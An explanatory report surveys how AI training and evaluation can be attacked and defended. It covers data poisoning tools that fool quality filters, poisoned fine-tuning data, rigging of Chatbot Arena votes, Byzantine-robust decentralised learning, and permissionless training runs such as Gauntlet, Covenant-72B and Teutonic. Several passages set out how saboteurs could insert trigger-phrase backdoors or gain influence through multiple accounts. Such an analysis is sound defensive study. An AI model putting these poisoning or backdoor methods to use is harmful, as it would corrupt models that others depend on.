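Such filters look mainly at form. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the output of tools that opponents of AI have built to spoil training data. One tool, Poison Fountain, lets website owners serve AI companies' crawlers fluent text and code full of deliberate errors. Three researchers checked a sample by hand and found defects in 66.5% of the code. Yet a standard public filter passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, nearly the same share as for real code (95.0%). Other tools trap crawlers in endless pages of nonsense. Adding a full stop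 to the end of each paragraph of this nonsense raised its pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%.

Little of this material seems to have reached training sets so far. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, only 14 of them from Poison Fountain, and one page of nonsense in the released training dataset FineWeb. But they could search only for addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit.

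Using a language model instead of simple filters doesn't yet solve the problem of identifying defective documents. Three researchers agreed almost perfectly on which documents were defective (a kappa of 0.92), but six language models given the same instructions agreed with them much less (kappas of 0.16 to 0.57).

Poison aimed at fine-tuning can be even harder to spot. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 ordinary maths questions and answers. The filters that looked for unusual examples flagged the strangest 2%, which matched the true poisoned share. No real organiser would have that advantage. Most filters still found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. *TraceGuard* (2026) does not need to guess the share. It looks for groups of image-and-caption pairs that would push training in the same direction,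 and it suppressed various attacks across 19 test configurations. But it also removes good examples when the data contain no poison, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poison that can survive filtering even when the defender knows exactly which attack to look for.

### Rigging a public vote

Some projects collect only preferences from the public. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings. Hiding the names should stop people from voting for a favourite model.

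Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that an attacker can manipulate a leaderboard by working out which model wrote each answer, then voting for the one they want to promote or against a rival. In an offline copy of Chatbot Arena, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds could be enough, in tests on about 1.7 million past votes.

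Such a small number of votes is enough because the leading models have similar ratings. In the Elo system, which rankings of this type resemble, a model rated 10 points above another should win 51.4% of contests between them. If a model has won half of 10,000 votes against equally rated opponents, about 300 extra wins would raise its rating by 10 points, possibly past several rivals.

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) traces the problem to a lack of checks on who is voting and whether they are paying attention. In its simulation, rigged votes making up 10% of the total moved each of three models by more than four places. Huang and colleagues worked with the Arena's developers on countermeasures, including logins and tests that are hard for automated programs, which they calculate make an attack much more expensive. These measures add a cost for each additional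 voter but don't identify dishonest votes, and the Arena's operator has to decide which accounts are real.

The operator can also unintentionally make cheating easier. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the Arena told companies when it began testing their models and which aliases the models would appear under. Knowing the alias helps a company identify its own model with less guesswork.

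## Who combines the updates if no single server is trusted?

Whoever runs the server in federated learning can drop a rival's update, add one of their own or send different models to different contributors. Medians, size limits and loss tests don't prevent this, because the server applies them. Competing companies may not accept anybody in that role, and training also stops if the server fails. The contributors can instead combine the updates among themselves or share the job among several machines, but then they have to agree on a result while some of them may be lying.

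### Averaging with neighbours

In gossip averaging, each contributor trains its own copy of the model, sends it to the contributors it has a connection to (its neighbours), and replaces it with a weighted average of its own copy and theirs:

$$x_i^{t+1}=\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j^t .$$

Here $x_i^t$ is contributor $i$'s model in round $t$, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight $i$ gives to $j$'s model, with each contributor's weights adding up to 1. Repeated rounds bring all the models to the average of the starting models if everyone is honest, every contributor is reachable from every other, and any two contributors give each other's models equal weight.

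Suppose four hospitals, A to D, send each other their estimates of the average stay, and each hospital gives all four estimates a weight of 1/4. A starts at 2 days, B at 4 and C at 6, so the honest average is 4. D lies, sending −12 to A, 4 to B and 20 to C. A then computes (2 + 4 + 6 − 12)/4 = 0, while B gets 4 and C gets 8. The honest hospitals' estimates spanned 4 days before the exchange and span 8 days after it. A dishonest contributor to a central server can make everyone's model wrong, but here D can also keep the others from ever having the same model.

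If each hospital instead takes the median (the average of the middle two values), D can do less damage. Its best option is to send each hospital's own number back to it. A sees 2, 2, 4 and 6 and moves to 3, while C sees 2, 4, 6 and 6 and moves to 5. The gap between them halves in every round, so the hospitals still converge.

Without B, D can keep A and C apart indefinitely by sending 2 to A and 6 to C. A sees 2, 2 and 6 and stays at 2, while C sees 2, 6 and 6 and stays at 6. A cannot tell whether C or D is lying. The hospitals can tolerate one liar among four but not among three, unless they can prove to one another what D told each of them.

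### Clipped gossip

The median has a serious weakness in a network where contributors have only a few neighbours, because it ignores a neighbour who brings news from far away. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, had each contributor limit how far any neighbour can pull it:

$$x_i^{t+1}=\sum_j W_{ij}\Big(x_i^t+\mathrm{Clip}(x_j^t-x_i^t,\ \tau_i)\Big),$$

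where Clip shortens any difference longer than $\tau_i$ to that length. With a limit of 2 days, D's −12 pulls A down by 2 instead of 14. A moves to 2 + (2 + 2 − 2)/4 = 2.5, and C moves to 5.5.

The limit has to shrink as the models come together. If it stayed at 2, the gap between A and C would stop closing at 1.33 days, where D's pull balances the pull of the honest hospitals. The limit that He and colleagues use in their proof depends on which neighbours are honest, and nobody knows that. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) makes the same criticism. In their experiments, He and colleagues instead set the limit by a practical rule based on the closest neighbours, which worked well.

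Clipped gossip was tested on two tightly connected groups of contributors joined by a single link. One group had images of the digits 0 to 4, the other had 5 to 9, and all the contributors were honest. With the geometric median or the trimmed mean, models in the first group reached only 50% accuracy. The group's one contributor on the link received a single unusual message among many similar ones and discarded it, so the group never learned the other five digits. Clipped gossip did about as well as plain averaging, because it reduces the influence of an unusual message without discarding it.

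When both groups had the same kind of data, the loss was easier to miss. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with the geometric median or trimmed mean, the averaged model within each group was more than 80% accurate, but the average across both groups was less than 30% accurate because the groups had converged to different models.

### Why the connections set the limit

He and colleagues also showed that a single liar in the right place can defeat every possible method. Take two groups of ten hospitals, joined by one link, and a liar with one link into each group. The liar is one of 21 members and holds 2 of the 93 connections. Everyone in the first group starts with the value 0. Consider two cases:

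- The second group also has 0, and the liar pretends to be the gateway to a third group of ten hospitals, all with 1. The true average is 0.
- The second group has 1, and the liar pretends to be the gateway to ten hospitals with 0. The true average is 0.5.

In both cases the first group is in contact with one group at 0 and another at 1, so it has to give the same answer both times and is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. A list of members and digital signatures would expose the ten invented hospitals, but everyone would need to know everyone else's identity, and He and colleagues consider the extra messages very inefficient.

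The dishonest share of the membership therefore says little about the danger. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, worked out what to measure in its place. They call a method robust on a network if one round always brings the honest models closer, on average, to where their average started:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert x_i^{+}-\bar x_H\rVert^2\ \le\ r\,\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert x_i-\bar x_H\rVert^2,\qquad r<1 .$$

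$H$ is the set of honest contributors, $\bar x_H$ is the average of their models before the round, and $x_i^{+}$ is contributor $i$'s model after the round. For the four hospitals above, $r$ is 4 under the attack on plain gossip, 0.25 under the attack on the median, and 0.56 with clipping at 2 days.

Whether a guarantee is possible depends on two numbers. The first, $b$, is the largest number of dishonest neighbours that any honest contributor has, if all connections count equally. The second, $\mu_2$, is the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network, which is zero if the honest contributors are split into disconnected groups and equals their number if they are all directly connected. Gaucher and colleagues proved that no method can offer a guarantee based on these two numbers when $2b\ge\mu_2$.

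They also extended the robustness coefficient for combining rules to networks. Their version, $\rho$, compares a rule's worst error with the distances between a contributor's model and its honest neighbours' models. A rule works whenever $2\rho b<\mu_2$, so $\rho=1$ is the best possible. Gaucher and colleagues reach $\rho=1$ only with a clipping limit that requires knowing who is honest. Their practical rule sets the limit at the $2b$-th largest difference and has $\rho=2$, so it needs $4b<\mu_2$. Hospital A's differences are 2, 4 and 14, so its limit is the second largest, 4. The gap between A and C then shrinks by a quarter per round under D's attack, although the proof does not cover one liar in four.

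The table applies these conditions to 20 honest hospitals.

| Connections between the honest hospitals | $\mu_2$ | Dishonest neighbours each may have, best possible guarantee | With the practical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in direct contact | 20 | 9 | 4 |
| Two groups of ten, five links per hospital to the other group | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Two groups of ten, one link per hospital to the other group | 2 | 0 | 0 |
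| Two groups of ten, one link in all | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

When every participant can communicate with every other, the limit on dishonest participants is one third for any method and one fifth for the practical rule. A zero in the table means that some network with that connectivity is open to attack, not that every attack succeeds, and a particular network may hold up better.

Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack for someone who knows how the network is connected. It finds the two halves with the fewest links between them and pushes their models apart. In tests on handwritten digits with two groups of 13 honest contributors, it did more damage to three older methods, including clipped gossip, than earlier attacks did. The team's own rule for combining updates held up well, but they ran each learning experiment only once.

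The easiest remedy is to add links. When He and colleagues added one random link between their two groups, clipped gossip learned noticeably faster. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) extends this by having each contributor fetch models from a few random peers, so there is no fixed weak point to attack. A contributor can still draw a dishonest majority by chance. If 10% of a large group is dishonest and each contributor asks ten peers, this happens about once in 7,000 draws, or about 13 times when 90 honest contributors train for 1,000 rounds.

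### Learning together is agreeing on an average

How much of this difficulty comes from learning, and how much from having to agree? El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, proved that the two problems are the same. They define averaging agreement as a task in which every honest contributor starts with a list of numbers and must finish with one that is close to the others' and close to the average of the honest starting lists. In symbols, if $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two honest contributors, $x$ are the starting lists and $y$ the final ones, a method run at precision $N$ must achieve

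$$\Delta(y)\le\frac{\Delta(x)}{2^N}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert\bar y-\bar x\rVert\le C\,\Delta(x).$$

The constant $C$ measures how far liars can drag the average. (This is the version for methods that involve no chance.)

Contributors who can agree on an approximate average of their lists of numbers can also train a model together. In each round, they compute their gradients, use the agreement method to average them, take a training step, and then average the resulting models the same way to stop them drifting apart. Conversely, contributors who can train together can find an approximate average by each using the distance from their starting list as their loss, which makes the trained model the average. Any limit on how closely they can agree therefore also limits how well they can learn, whatever the model.

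El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that messages may arrive arbitrarily late. With $n$ contributors, $f$ of them dishonest, nobody can wait for more than $n-f$ messages, since the dishonest contributors may never send theirs. But the missing messages could be from honest contributors who are slow, and $f$ of those received could be dishonest. That leaves $n-2f$ honest messages, which outnumber the dishonest ones only if $n>3f$. El-Mhamdi's group proved that no method works with $3f$ or fewer contributors, and gave one that works with $3f+1$. A more accurate method needs at least $6f+1$. If messages always arrive on time, the requirements fall to $2f+1$ and $4f+1$.

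The method for $3f+1$ contributors uses reliable broadcast, in which contributors confirm to one another what they have received, so a dishonest one can't send different updates to different contributors. They then apply the trimmed mean. The method slowed training more than tenfold in tests that allowed for one dishonest machine. The more accurate method doesn't need the broadcast. It took at most 1.7 times as long as plain averaging when everyone had similar data, but considerably longer when the data differed.

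### Several servers or a committee

A less resource-intensive arrangement runs several copies of the server under different owners. Contributors send their updates to all of them and take, for example, the median of the models that come back. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe an earlier system of this kind, ByzSGD, which tolerates dishonesty in up to a third of the servers and a third of the contributors.

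An open project with no obvious server owner can draw a committee from its contributors. Committee votes usually fail once a third of the members are dishonest, so a small committee is risky. If 20% of contributors are dishonest, a random committee of ten has four or more dishonest members 12% of the time, while a random committee of 100 has 34 or more about 0.07% of the time. Weighting votes by reputation helps only as far as the reputations are accurate.

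Checking the sum is easy because any committee member with the updates can recompute it. But this requires showing the updates to the whole committee, whereas with a single server, only that server would see them.

### What a ledger settles

A blockchain is a record that many computers copy and extend by a common procedure, so no single computer can change an old entry unnoticed. In collaborative training, it can record who the members are, which updates arrived in time, which version of the model is current and who gets paid. The updates are usually too big to store there, so contributors publish short fingerprints of them and send the files separately.

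A ledger would have stopped D from telling each hospital something different, because D has to publish one number and everyone applies the same rule to the same four numbers. But D can still publish 20, and with plain averaging all four hospitals would then agree on 8 days. The ledger would permanently and accurately record that result without preventing it. Only the combining rule can limit the damage. Using the median instead of the average would give 5 days.

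Paying contributors fairly also takes trusted test data. *Swarm learning network for privacy-preserving and collaborative deep learning assisted diagnosis*, a study of fracture diagnosis at several centres, argues that a blockchain's traceability ensures fair credit and pay for everyone who supplies images, labels or algorithms. But a record that a hospital supplied 10,000 labelled images doesn't establish what they were worth. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their network, which has no central server, also needs an outside benchmark.

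### Swarm Learning

The best-known medical version is Swarm Learning, which Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021), in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning*, published in *Nature* with engineers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). It works as follows:

1. A new member registers through a program on a private blockchain, which accepts only members with prior authorisation, and downloads the model.
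2. Each member trains the model on its own data for a set period.
3. The members elect one of themselves as leader.
4. The leader merges everyone's parameters and sends out the result, and training continues with a new election at the next merge.

Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues trained models to recognise leukaemia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung disease, using more than 16,400 records of gene activity in blood from 127 clinical studies and more than 95,000 chest X-rays. Swarm-trained models did better than those trained at single sites, and about as well as models trained on the pooled data. When the researchers split three tuberculosis sites into six smaller ones, only the single-site models got worse. In one COVID-19 test, a swarm model trained on data from six European medical centres recognised cases from all of them, while a model trained at one centre performed poorly on patients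 from the others.

This is good evidence that training works without a permanent server, but it isn't evidence about hospitals that distrust each other. The whole network ran on two HPE servers, with a separate software container for each "hospital". The scenarios varied the amount and mix of data at each site, but none included a dishonest site. Unless stated otherwise, the leader merged updates by plain averaging, which a single dishonest member can control. The paper describes the blockchain as providing "robust measures against dishonest participants", but it protects only against outsiders, not members.

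*Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* points out that Swarm Learning still has a central server, the leader, though the role passes from member to member. A dishonest leader can send out any model it likes. If a swarm of five picks its leader at random for each merge, one dishonest member has an 89% chance of leading at least once in ten merges. Rotation also lets every member eventually see the others' parameters, unless the members encrypt them.

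Later studies are closer to real use but are still research tests. The test of *SwarmMAP*, which identifies cell types from gene activity, used three separate computers to represent three institutions. The computers ran HPE's software, which includes components for managing identities and licences, so the members also rely on HPE.

The free edition of HPE's swarm learning software allows at most five members and offers three ways to merge updates: a weighted average, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. Mantovani, Scaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data*, used public intensive-care records to study the admission of new members to a swarm. Their main measure, swarm gain, is the model's performance with the newcomer divided by its performance without, so a value above 1 means that the newcomer's data helped. They deliberately gave every site the same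 mix of patients, so the study doesn't show how the measure would treat a hospital with rare kinds of patients.

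## What happened when model training was opened to strangers?

Swarm Learning admits only members with prior authorisation. The first projects that trained language models over the internet also chose their contributors. Some of them have accepted anyone with suitable hardware, but only since 2025. The largest of these open runs, Covenant-72B, produced a model about as capable as one that Meta trained in a data centre in 2023. This is good evidence that strangers will do useful training if a scoring system pays them for it. The evidence that the system can resist sabotage is weak, because neither of the two papers describing it reports a test against a deliberate attacker.

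### Runs for approved contributors

Volunteers were training models together by 2021, when Diskin and colleagues published *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*. *Covenant-72B* classes that effort as whitelisted, meaning the organisers approved the contributors.

The same label applies to INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained on a trillion tokens. It had up to 14 contributors at a time, each with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre cards. In its launch post, Prime Intellect invited anyone to contribute through its platform. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, people did so by renting cards that the company had selected, at about $20 an hour. So they could not connect their own machines, which probably removed most of the need to check the work.

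Nous Research coordinates its Psyche network through the Solana blockchain, and its *Democratizing AI* invites readers to contribute computing power. But only whitelisted contributors could join Psyche's first large run, which trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience.

INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's next project, drew on more than 800 machines, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The machines generated answers to problems, which the project used to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Generating the answers took about four times as much computing as the training itself. Contributors never sent model updates, so the project could check their work with TOPLOC.

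Pluralis, another company, opened up training further. In its Node-0 run, more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters, and each card held only a few of the layers. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes the protection against cheats as "a weak form of verification" that checks the integrity of the contributor's code. The company intends to add Byzantine-tolerant training and checks on each group of layers, a gap that SENTINEL tries to fill. The problems Snewin reports came from unreliable machines. Cards dropped out constantly, and some could average their gradients with only 10% of the others in their group. Such frequent honest failures make it hard for a system to recognise cheating.

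### How Gauntlet works

Gauntlet is the scoring system behind Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, designed it for the Bittensor blockchain. Anyone can register an account and submit updates without approval. Validators, which put up a stake of Bittensor's tokens and risk a penalty for dishonest scoring, decide how useful each contributor is, and the network pays contributors accordingly. Each round has five steps:

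1. Each contributor trains on data assigned to its account for that round and uploads a compressed update to its own cloud storage. Uploads outside a short time window don't count.
2. A validator runs quick checks on many contributors, always including those with the highest scores.
3. It picks a few contributors at random, measures what each one's update does to the model's loss, and ranks them.
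4. It adjusts the contributors' running scores and posts their shares of the reward on the blockchain.
5. Everybody downloads the updates of the top-scoring contributors and combines them in the same way, which gives everybody the same new model.

The measurement in step 3 is the loss test that Zeno and BANT use. For contributor $p$ with update $\Delta_p$, the score is

$$\text{LossScore}_p = L(\theta_t, D) - L(\theta_t-\beta\Delta_p,\,D),$$

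where $\theta_t$ is the current model, $D$ is a random sample of the training data and $L$ is the loss. The step size $\beta$ is smaller than the one used in training, because a single contributor's update is noisier than the combined one and a long step would often raise the loss by accident.

Gauntlet pays contributors for good updates, however they produced them. It pays more to a contributor who trains on twice as much data as instructed, while Verde and proof-of-learning would reject that contributor because the result wouldn't match a repeat of the prescribed work.

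**Catching copies.** Since a copied update can pass a loss test, the validator applies the test twice, to the data $D_p$ that it assigned to the contributor and to random data $D_{\text{rand}}$. It then adjusts a running average:

$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\mu_p+(1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p(D_p)-\text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{rand}})\big).$$

Training on a text lowers the loss on that text more than on others, so an honest contributor usually gets +1. If this happens in 80% of tests, $\mu_p$ settles around 0.6. A copied update comes from someone else's data, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative and $\mu_p$ stays near zero. The same holds for someone who sends identical updates from several accounts.

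However, only the sign of the difference counts, so a cheater could in principle copy a good update and add a little training on its own assigned data, which might be enough to change the sign. It would have to do both before the upload window closed.

**Ranking over time.** A contributor doing the same thing can get very different loss scores in consecutive rounds, and the validator can't test everyone each round. Lidin and colleagues found that the order of contributors within a round was much more stable, so they feed only the order into OpenSkill, a rating system for games with many players. As with Elo ratings, a contributor's rating rises if they keep finishing above highly rated rivals. Their overall score is this rating multiplied by $\mu_p$. Newcomers start with $\mu_p=0$, so a cheat who returns under a new name starts again with a score of zero.

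**Staying in step.** An update computed from an outdated model is of little use, so each contributor also sends two numbers from every block of its model's parameters. The validator computes

$$\text{SyncScore}=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\theta_i^{\text{validator}}-\theta_i^{\text{contributor}}\big|,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters sent and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In the first version of the scheme, every round moved each parameter up or down by exactly $\alpha$, so the score roughly counts the rounds by which a contributor is behind. It undercounts when the moves cancel. If the directions were random, a contributor three rounds behind would score 1.5 on average. A score above 3 fails, as does a late, missing or badly formatted update, and each failure multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75. Five failures in a row cut it to less than a quarter.

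Gauntlet rescales all the selected updates to the same length before combining them, much as FLTrust does, so that one oversized update can't control the average. Lidin and colleagues can do this because contributors train on random pieces of one dataset, so honest updates should have similar lengths. That may not hold for a hospital with rare patients.

The equal scaling matters more than Lidin and colleagues suggest. In their published algorithm, the validator reduces each update to its signs before testing it, so an update a million times too long gets the same loss score as one of normal length, although they write that badly scaled updates will often get poor scores.

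The validator subtracts the lowest score in the group from everyone's score, squares the results and pays in proportion. This is meant to make one strong account earn more than many weak ones. Suppose four rivals each score 5 above the lowest. Someone with ten graphics cards would earn half the rewards by running one account that scores 10 above the lowest, but only about 9% by running ten accounts that each score 1 above it.

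| Use of the ten cards | Sum of scores | Share of pay without squaring | Sum of squared scores | Share of pay with squaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 10 | 33% | 100 | 50% |
| Ten accounts | 10 | 33% | 10 | 9% |

The example assumes that ten times the computing gives ten times the score, but the scheme doesn't guarantee this. The score depends on how reliably a contributor beats others, which may not rise in proportion to the number of cards. With squaring, one account pays better only if it scores more than $\sqrt{10}$ (about 3.2) times as much as each of the ten small ones. If it scored only 3 times as much, it would earn 8% and the ten accounts together 9%. In a simulation by Lidin and colleagues, a contributor who trained on twice the usual data clearly outranked one who didn't, but it is an open question whether the gap is wide enough to make splitting unprofitable.

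### The first open run

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model for 20,000 rounds on FineWeb-Edu, and paid contributors in real tokens. They describe the run as the first fully permissionless one to train a language model from scratch. In each round, the validators compared five contributors, and the model incorporated updates from the 15 highest-scoring contributors.

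The result was close to that of ordinary training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the open model and a centrally trained one both scored 51.0%. On PIQA, which covers everyday physical reasoning, the open model scored 71.4% and the central one 71.9%. Both models trained for the same number of rounds, but the contributors may have used more data. The central model was trained on 120 billion tokens, while Lidin and colleagues estimate the open model's total at 100 to 200 billion. The open model improved faster in the first half of the run, which suggests that contributors did process more data than the standard script asked for, as the reward scheme was designed to encourage.

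### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI, whose team includes most of the designers of Gauntlet, then applied the scheme to a model 60 times larger. *Covenant-72B* (March 2026) reports that each contributor needed at least eight B200 cards, Nvidia's successor to the H100, so hobbyists could not take part. In each round, contributors trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold. At that pace, the 6,190 rounds would have taken about three months.

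The table compares the result with two earlier internet runs and two models trained in data centres. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Open to anyone | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | No | 32.7% | 70.3% | 63.3% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | No | 24.2% | 63.7% | 57.0% |
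| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Yes | 67.1% | 80.6% | 75.9% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | Data centre | 65.5% | 82.9% | 76.4% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | Data centre | 65.6% | 84.3% | 80.4% |

Covenant-72B scored higher than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU but lower on HellaSwag and on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Meta's model was trained on nearly twice as much data. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls Covenant-72B a model people would have been happy to use in 2023 or 2024 but "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

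Strangers supplied the computing, but the model's lead on MMLU came from the organisers' choice of the last 1.3% of the training data. After 1.09 trillion tokens of ordinary web text, the model scored 62.5%, below both data-centre models. The organisers then switched to 14 billion tokens from a mixture they had selected, including instructions, mathematics and computer code, and the score rose to 67.1%.

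On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round and 16.9 of the updates were incorporated into the model, below the organisers' maximum of 20. There were usually enough candidates to fill every place, which suggests that the validator rejected a fair number of submissions. *Covenant-72B* mentions low quality and suspected copying as grounds for rejection but doesn't give a count for either.

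The paper also reports at least 70 participants over the whole run, based on the identity numbers that accounts hold on Bittensor. It treats this figure as a minimum because a number can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several numbers, so the true count of independent participants could be higher or lower.

### What a saboteur could still do

Gauntlet seems to have kept out contributors who would fake work for money, since a network full of them couldn't have produced a model of this quality. There is less evidence that it stops people who want to harm the model. Lidin and colleagues tested their ranking on three simulated contributors, none of them malicious: a normal one, one with extra data and one that fell three rounds behind. They write that equal scaling greatly reduced the effect of Byzantine contributors in practice, but they give no figures. *Covenant-72B*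 reports no attacks, simulated or real.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a single bad update can do damage before the contributor's score falls. The second gap was wide in the 1.2-billion-parameter run. Validators ran the loss test on five contributors per round, but the model took in updates from 15, so at least ten were accepted on the basis of past scores. An attacker could train honestly until it reached the top 15 and then send a malicious update, with a good chance of escaping the test that round. Equal scaling would limit the attacker's share to one fifteenth of the combined update.

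A saboteur could gain more influence over the model by running more accounts. Squared rewards can at most make this unprofitable. They don't limit influence, because every selected account counts equally in the combined update. A saboteur with eight accounts in the top 15 would supply more than half of each update. In the Covenant-72B run, which had 20 places, a majority would have taken eleven accounts and 88 B200 cards, with every account training well enough to stay near the top of the ranking.

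Gauntlet requires contributors to use their assigned data but also lets them train on other texts, which leaves room for a backdoor. Someone could mix in examples that teach the model a hidden response to a trigger phrase and still lower the loss on ordinary web text, which is all that the validator measures. One poisoner among 17 might fail because the other contributors' updates would dilute the backdoor, but nobody has published a test.

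### What stayed central

In both of these open runs, the organisers kept most of the curator's first job, choosing the data. For Covenant-72B, they picked a public collection of web text called DCLM, prepared it in advance and assigned pieces of it to contributors. This is sensible because it gives validators something to test updates against. But contributors therefore have no say in what the model learns, and its quality depends on people whom the network doesn't check.

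The organisers also adjusted the training while it ran. When fewer contributors than expected joined, the organisers held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to lengthen the run. When progress later stalled, they reduced the size of the combined updates. They also did the final fine-tuning themselves, turning the model into a chat assistant.

Bittensor has several validators and a procedure for merging their scores. For simplicity, though, Lidin and colleagues had the validator with the largest stake publish the list of accepted contributors and the saved copies of the model that newcomers start from. Contributors who ignored the list would have ended up with models that differed from the shared one and lost their pay. One validator therefore decided whose work counted in each round, and a party that staked more tokens could have replaced it.

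All the updates also passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Cloud storage avoids the difficulties of connecting home and office networks directly, and it gives every upload a reliable timestamp, which is needed to enforce the deadline. Lidin and colleagues accept that it makes the run depend on the provider's reliability. The provider could also stop a run by closing the accounts.

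### The quarrel over Bittensor

A month after the Covenant-72B report, these dependencies became the subject of a public dispute. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports accusations by Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, against Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor. Both men co-wrote the Gauntlet paper. Three people jointly hold the keys for upgrading the network, and Dare alleged that Steeves in effect controls all three. He also accused Steeves of suspending token payments to Covenant's projects and selling tokens to put pressure on the company.

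Steeves denied most of this the next day. According to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had no power to suspend payments. He also said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's projects, less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, because the projects were no longer running. He did not respond to the claim about the upgrade keys.

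Steeves said in his defence that his sales changed the payments just as anyone's trades do. If so, a large holder can reduce what a project's contributors earn by selling, without any special privilege. Gauntlet relies on pay to keep strangers honest, and the value of that pay depends on a market. Bittensor's main token fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Covenant's announcement.

Ownership of the project also turned out to be centralised. *TAO Daily*, a news site that favours Bittensor, reported in *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026) that Steeves had rebuilt Covenant's part of the network within days under the name Teutonic. But Dare still held the owner's key, and Steeves advised people not to buy the project's token until this was resolved.

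### A contest between whole models

Teutonic dropped Gauntlet. Steeves, who says he wrote the original mechanism, told *TAO Daily*'s readers through a Discord message that it forced everyone onto the same hardware and left them little room to improve the training. In the new scheme, contributors submit complete models:

1. A contributor takes the current best model, called the king, and trains it further with any data and any hardware.
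2. It submits the result as a challenger.
3. An evaluator measures the loss of both models on the same texts. The submission's place on the blockchain determines which texts, so both models face identical ones.
4. The evaluator estimates a range for the challenger's average improvement by resampling the results 10,000 times. The challenger becomes king only if the low end of that range is above 0.0015.

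dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the card that accompanies the finished model, reports a contest that lasted from 2 June to 10 August 2026. There were 2,163 challenges, of which 203 succeeded. With the contest's significance level of 0.001, luck alone would explain only about two successes if every challenger had been exactly as good as the threshold. The best model has 8.6 billion parameters and scored 75.3% on MMLU, eight points more than Covenant-72B with about an eighth of its parameters. Its average over 11 benchmarks was 62.3%, compared with 57.6%.

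This design solves the copying problem because a copy of the king shows no improvement and loses. It needs no deadline, assigned data or check that contributors are synchronised. Memorising the test is impractical because the texts come from a pool of more than four trillion tokens.

Teutonic is much more exposed to sabotage than Gauntlet. Gauntlet's equal scaling prevents the model replacement attack described by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, but Teutonic's contest works by replacing the whole model. A challenger with a hidden backdoor would become king as long as it also lowered the loss on ordinary text by the required margin. Later kings would inherit the backdoor, though further training might weaken it. Contributors also choose their own training data, whereas Gauntlet's organisers specified what people should train on. The card neither names the datasets used to compare the models nor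 assesses whether any benchmark questions had leaked into them.

A larger contest is planned. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a starting model for it with about 110 billion parameters, all still set to random values.

### Newer projects and the limits of scale

Other new projects have left the trust problem for later or dealt with only part of it. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* reports training at the hundred-billion-parameter scale on machines in different places, and lists permissionless participation as something the company still plans to demonstrate. CrowdGPT, a community project, asks the public to contribute computing to an open model. *Crowd-v1* (Vxtzq, 2026) lets users verify that nobody has altered the model's parameters since publication, but a model that a contributor poisoned during training would pass this check.

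Many proposals for regulating AI assume that powerful models will come from a few big data centres that governments can monitor, so the potential size of internet training runs matters to regulators. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had used about a thousandth of the computing behind the leading models of the time. Covenant-72B, then still in training, used about eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 by Epoch AI's way of counting, still far less than the leading models. The computing used by internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both rates held, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

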